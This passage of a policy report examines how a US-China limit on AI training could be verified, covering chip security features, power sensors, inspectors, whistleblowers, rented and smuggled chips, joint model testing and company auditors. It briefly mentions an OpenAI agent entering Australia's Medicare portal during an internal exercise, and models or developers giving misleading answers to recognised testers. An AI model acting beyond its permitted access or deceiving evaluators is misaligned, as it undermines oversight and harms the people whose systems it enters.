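Forged records are a more serious problem. Shavit's method needs a test that a state could not fool even by spending more on the forgery than the original run cost. No such test existed in 2023, and researchers had already defeated earlier, simpler versions. Many older chips also lack the necessary security features, and some AI chips do other work, such as climate modelling, that the method would have to exempt. Shavit gave no total cost but warned that developers would accept a 1 per cent increase in their computing bills much more readily than a 20 per cent increase.

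### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four questions: whether the developer described its work accurately, whether that work followed the rules, whether the declared data centres did anything else, and whether there are any undeclared data centres. A cheat needs to defeat only the weakest of the four checks. They propose six "layers", or ways of answering these questions, so that verification can still work if one layer fails.

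| Layer | What it could show | What it might miss or expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which code, data and model the chip used | Attackers might falsify the record | Basic versions exist but are probably not secure enough |
| Taps on the links between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Work inside a single server; the taps could be used for spying | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
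| Sensors for power and heat | Whether chips worked harder than declared | Small amounts of undeclared work | Needs new sensors, tests and trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any kind of violation | Cheating by a small, loyal group | Could start with little preparation |
| Staff interviews | Any kind of violation, through inconsistent answers | Well-prepared lies | Could start with little preparation |
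| National intelligence | Any kind of violation, including hidden sites | Evidence that a government can't share | Already in use |

Features inside the chip give the clearest view but are the hardest to trust. The company that designs a chip usually wants speed more than security, and a rival government may control the factory. Baker and colleagues point out that a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security component in 2020, despite its high security certification. Manufacturers can't repair some flaws after a chip is made, so fixing them would mean replacing the chips. At $30,000 each, replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, and replacing all of today's roughly 20 million leading chips would cost about $600 billion.

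Tracking and remote-shutdown features in chips also worry the country being monitored. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia because they suspected its H20 chip had such features, which Nvidia denied. Nvidia now requires Southeast Asian data centres to use its tracking software if they want to become official cloud partners, according to Tom's Hardware. Beijing would be very unlikely to accept an American company as its inspector, so both governments would need to be able to examine the design of any reporting device.

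Separate devices attached to existing chips avoid some of these problems, because both sides could build them to a simple, open design. Precise checks might require one device per chip, or millions in total. One per rack would be cheaper but would leave more room for undeclared work.

As of early 2025, most of the technical problems that Baker and colleagues list were receiving little or no research. They mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of devices, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for related work. They conclude that cheats could probably get around the technical layers until research progresses substantially, but that staff-based checks could provide some assurance sooner.

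*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper, proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster of AI chips without a processor that both sides have to trust. This would give inspectors raw evidence about a declared data centre, which they would then have to analyse. The method doesn't attempt to find undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and conclude that these, too, pay more attention to monitoring known chips than to finding hidden ones.

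Secrecy affects all of these methods. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. Harack and Trager's colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describe the ideal scheme as one that proves compliance while keeping each side's most important secrets secure. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could achieve this. That is a reasonable goal for commercial models, but such a scheme is much less likely to persuade a defence ministry, which may regard even the number of chips it owns as secret.

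### Inspectors and insiders

Unlike sensors, visiting inspectors can compare a building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, check that the declared chips are there, and see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment. They can't tell how the chips were used before the visit without access to records. The host also risks letting in a spy, although arms-control inspectors have long worked under escort.

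Training a leading model involves many people, any of whom could reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues count 287 credited contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Interviewers could ask dozens of engineers the same narrow questions separately and look for inconsistencies. A whistleblower programme could offer rewards and regular private meetings with inspectors, so that asking for a meeting wouldn't make an employee stand out.

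These methods cost little, but they don't work equally well everywhere. California's SB 53 protects employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks to American authorities. It doesn't protect an engineer who reports them to Beijing, and that engineer could be prosecuted for passing on trade secrets. A Chinese engineer who spoke to Washington would face far greater danger. Both governments would have to legalise a narrow kind of disclosure to agreed inspectors, and employees would have to believe the protection was real. A secret project could also employ only a few carefully chosen people, and may need fewer of them as AI takes over more of the engineering.

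### Better methods, rented chips and smuggled chips

As training becomes more efficient, any useful ceiling will have to fall towards sizes that satellites can't see. If developers halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes a 45-megawatt site today would take about 11 megawatts in two years. Governments could try to restrict the research behind these gains, which is the subject of *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), but a new training method is much easier to hide than a data centre. Baker and colleagues think the spread of a given capability probably can't be prevented indefinitely. In their view, verification should focus on the most advanced models and give countries time to prepare defences.

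A limit also has to cover computing that a country's companies use abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in November 2026, estimates that rented foreign data centres provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power and about a third of the part suitable for training the most advanced models, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. That would be enough for about 37 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative, and in April it estimated the rented share of all Chinese AI computing at more than a third.

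Rented chips are relatively easy to monitor. Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94 per cent of the overseas computing that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. The operators of the Johor sites have contracts, electricity bills and American suppliers. The US chip rules of November 2026 require a licence to supply foreign data centres that give Chinese companies access to computing equivalent to more than about 760 H100s. If the rules drive Chinese developers towards domestic or smuggled chips, Washington will slow them down but also lose sight of some of their work.

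The new rules already depend on a check that researchers have found difficult. They exempt chips used only for commercial recommendation systems, which choose the videos or products a customer sees. ChinaTalk reports that 69 per cent of the revenue of DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, comes from one company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. American officials would have to verify that this customer's chips were ranking videos, not training a general-purpose model. This would be a useful trial of power sensors or network taps, since the data centre would have a reason to cooperate because it needs the exemption.

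The rules also don't currently cover Chinese companies renting chips inside the United States, according to ChinaTalk. In January, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would give the Commerce Department authority over remote access to restricted technology. The Senate had not acted on it by 12 November, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Enforcement is also uncertain. About a week after the rules came out, Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate the chief executive who had resigned.

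Smuggled chips are harder to count. Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. The estimate excludes rented computing, so ChinaTalk's figure of 1.2 million does not measure the same thing. The two figures also describe different dates, so adding them would be misleading.

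Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports another Epoch estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it. Nvidia says recent court cases show diversion of less than 0.5% of controlled American products. These claims conflict less than they seem to, since a small share of America's output could be a large share of China's supply. But court cases include only smugglers who were caught, so Nvidia's figure is probably too low.

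The evidence on individual shipments is often incomplete. A security company found 32 banned Nvidia chips on China Telecom's network through exposed monitoring software but couldn't locate them physically, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Another Chinese company advertised Nvidia servers to Russian buyers, but trade records didn't show who made the processors it shipped, according to TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*. In a separate case, American prosecutors have accused defendants of deceiving inspectors with replica servers, according to Diario TI. Inspectors would therefore need to test a chip's identity electronically as well as count boxes.

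A training limit between Washington and Beijing would require each government to declare the computing its companies rent abroad, and countries such as Malaysia to admit inspectors. Chinese companies would have a reason to hide smuggled chips, because declaring them would mean admitting that they had been obtained illegally and might mean losing them. An amnesty for chips declared by a fixed date would make the first register more accurate, but it would also reward smuggling, which Congress would probably oppose.

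### Testing models together

An incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, so Abiri, writing in Caixin, turns next to duties before release. A promise to test models leaves fairly good evidence. Release dates are public, and a foreign government can often repeat tests on the released model. Repeating them is easier for Washington than for Beijing, because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs private.

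Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer might recognise the people running repeat tests and give them misleading answers, and that testing public products reveals nothing about models a company uses only internally. The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was taking part in an internal exercise, so a promise to test before release might not have covered it. A better promise would also require tests before a company gives a new model access to the internet or lets it work unsupervised.

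American and Chinese specialists could begin by testing the same published model with the same questions. If their scores differed, they could find out why before either government relied on the other's reports. These tests would expose no secrets, but they would reveal nothing about unreleased models. Each government could then test its own companies' models with agreed questions and exchange the results, though each would have to trust the other's testers.

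The most informative arrangement would let each side test the other's unreleased models with secret questions. Some AI chips have a feature called confidential computing that is meant to make this possible. The developer supplies an encrypted model and the tester supplies encrypted questions. The chip runs only a program that both have examined, and releases only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

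The British pilot shows that the method can work between willing partners, but not that it would survive an attack by a government with physical control of the chips. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could defeat current versions, and suggest a small, isolated cluster that both sides guard as an alternative. The choice of test also matters, because questions about biological weapons could teach the other side something dangerous. Tests of whether an agent stays within its assigned limits are less sensitive, and would help both governments decide what belongs in the incident channel.

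### What company auditors could tell governments

Governments also need to know that a company released the same model it tested. Outside evaluators working inside the company could confirm this and see models that the public can't. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such embedded evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to accepting them, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

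On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it gives no government a right to see an auditor's findings.

Embedded evaluators and auditors could supply different evidence. An evaluator with good access could record which models exist, when the company tested them, what went wrong and whether managers released a model despite a bad result. An auditor of internal controls would be more likely to check whether the company followed its own procedures, which is useful if those procedures are demanding, but a company can also comply fully with weak ones. Neither the evaluator nor the auditor would necessarily know about a secret government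 project or the chips another company was using.

These arrangements would help Washington first. A federal agency could ask evaluators to report incidents promptly, then decide what to send to Beijing through the channel. No Chinese company signed the accord, but Chinese rules have required security assessments for many public AI services since 2023. Beijing therefore also receives information before release, though much of it concerns political content. The two governments could ask their companies to report on the same few matters, such as unauthorised actions by agents and the results of agreed tests.

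Beijing would still doubt an American auditor whom the company chose and paid, and Washington would doubt a Chinese one who depended on the Communist Party's approval. Exchanging fingerprints of audit reports would reduce some of this suspicion by letting both governments check whether a report had been rewritten. An auditor could send them the fingerprint on the day it finished a report, while the report stayed at the company. If an incident later caused a dispute, the company could hand over the report to be checked against the fingerprint. The fingerprint couldn't show that the auditor had been honest or had seen every model.
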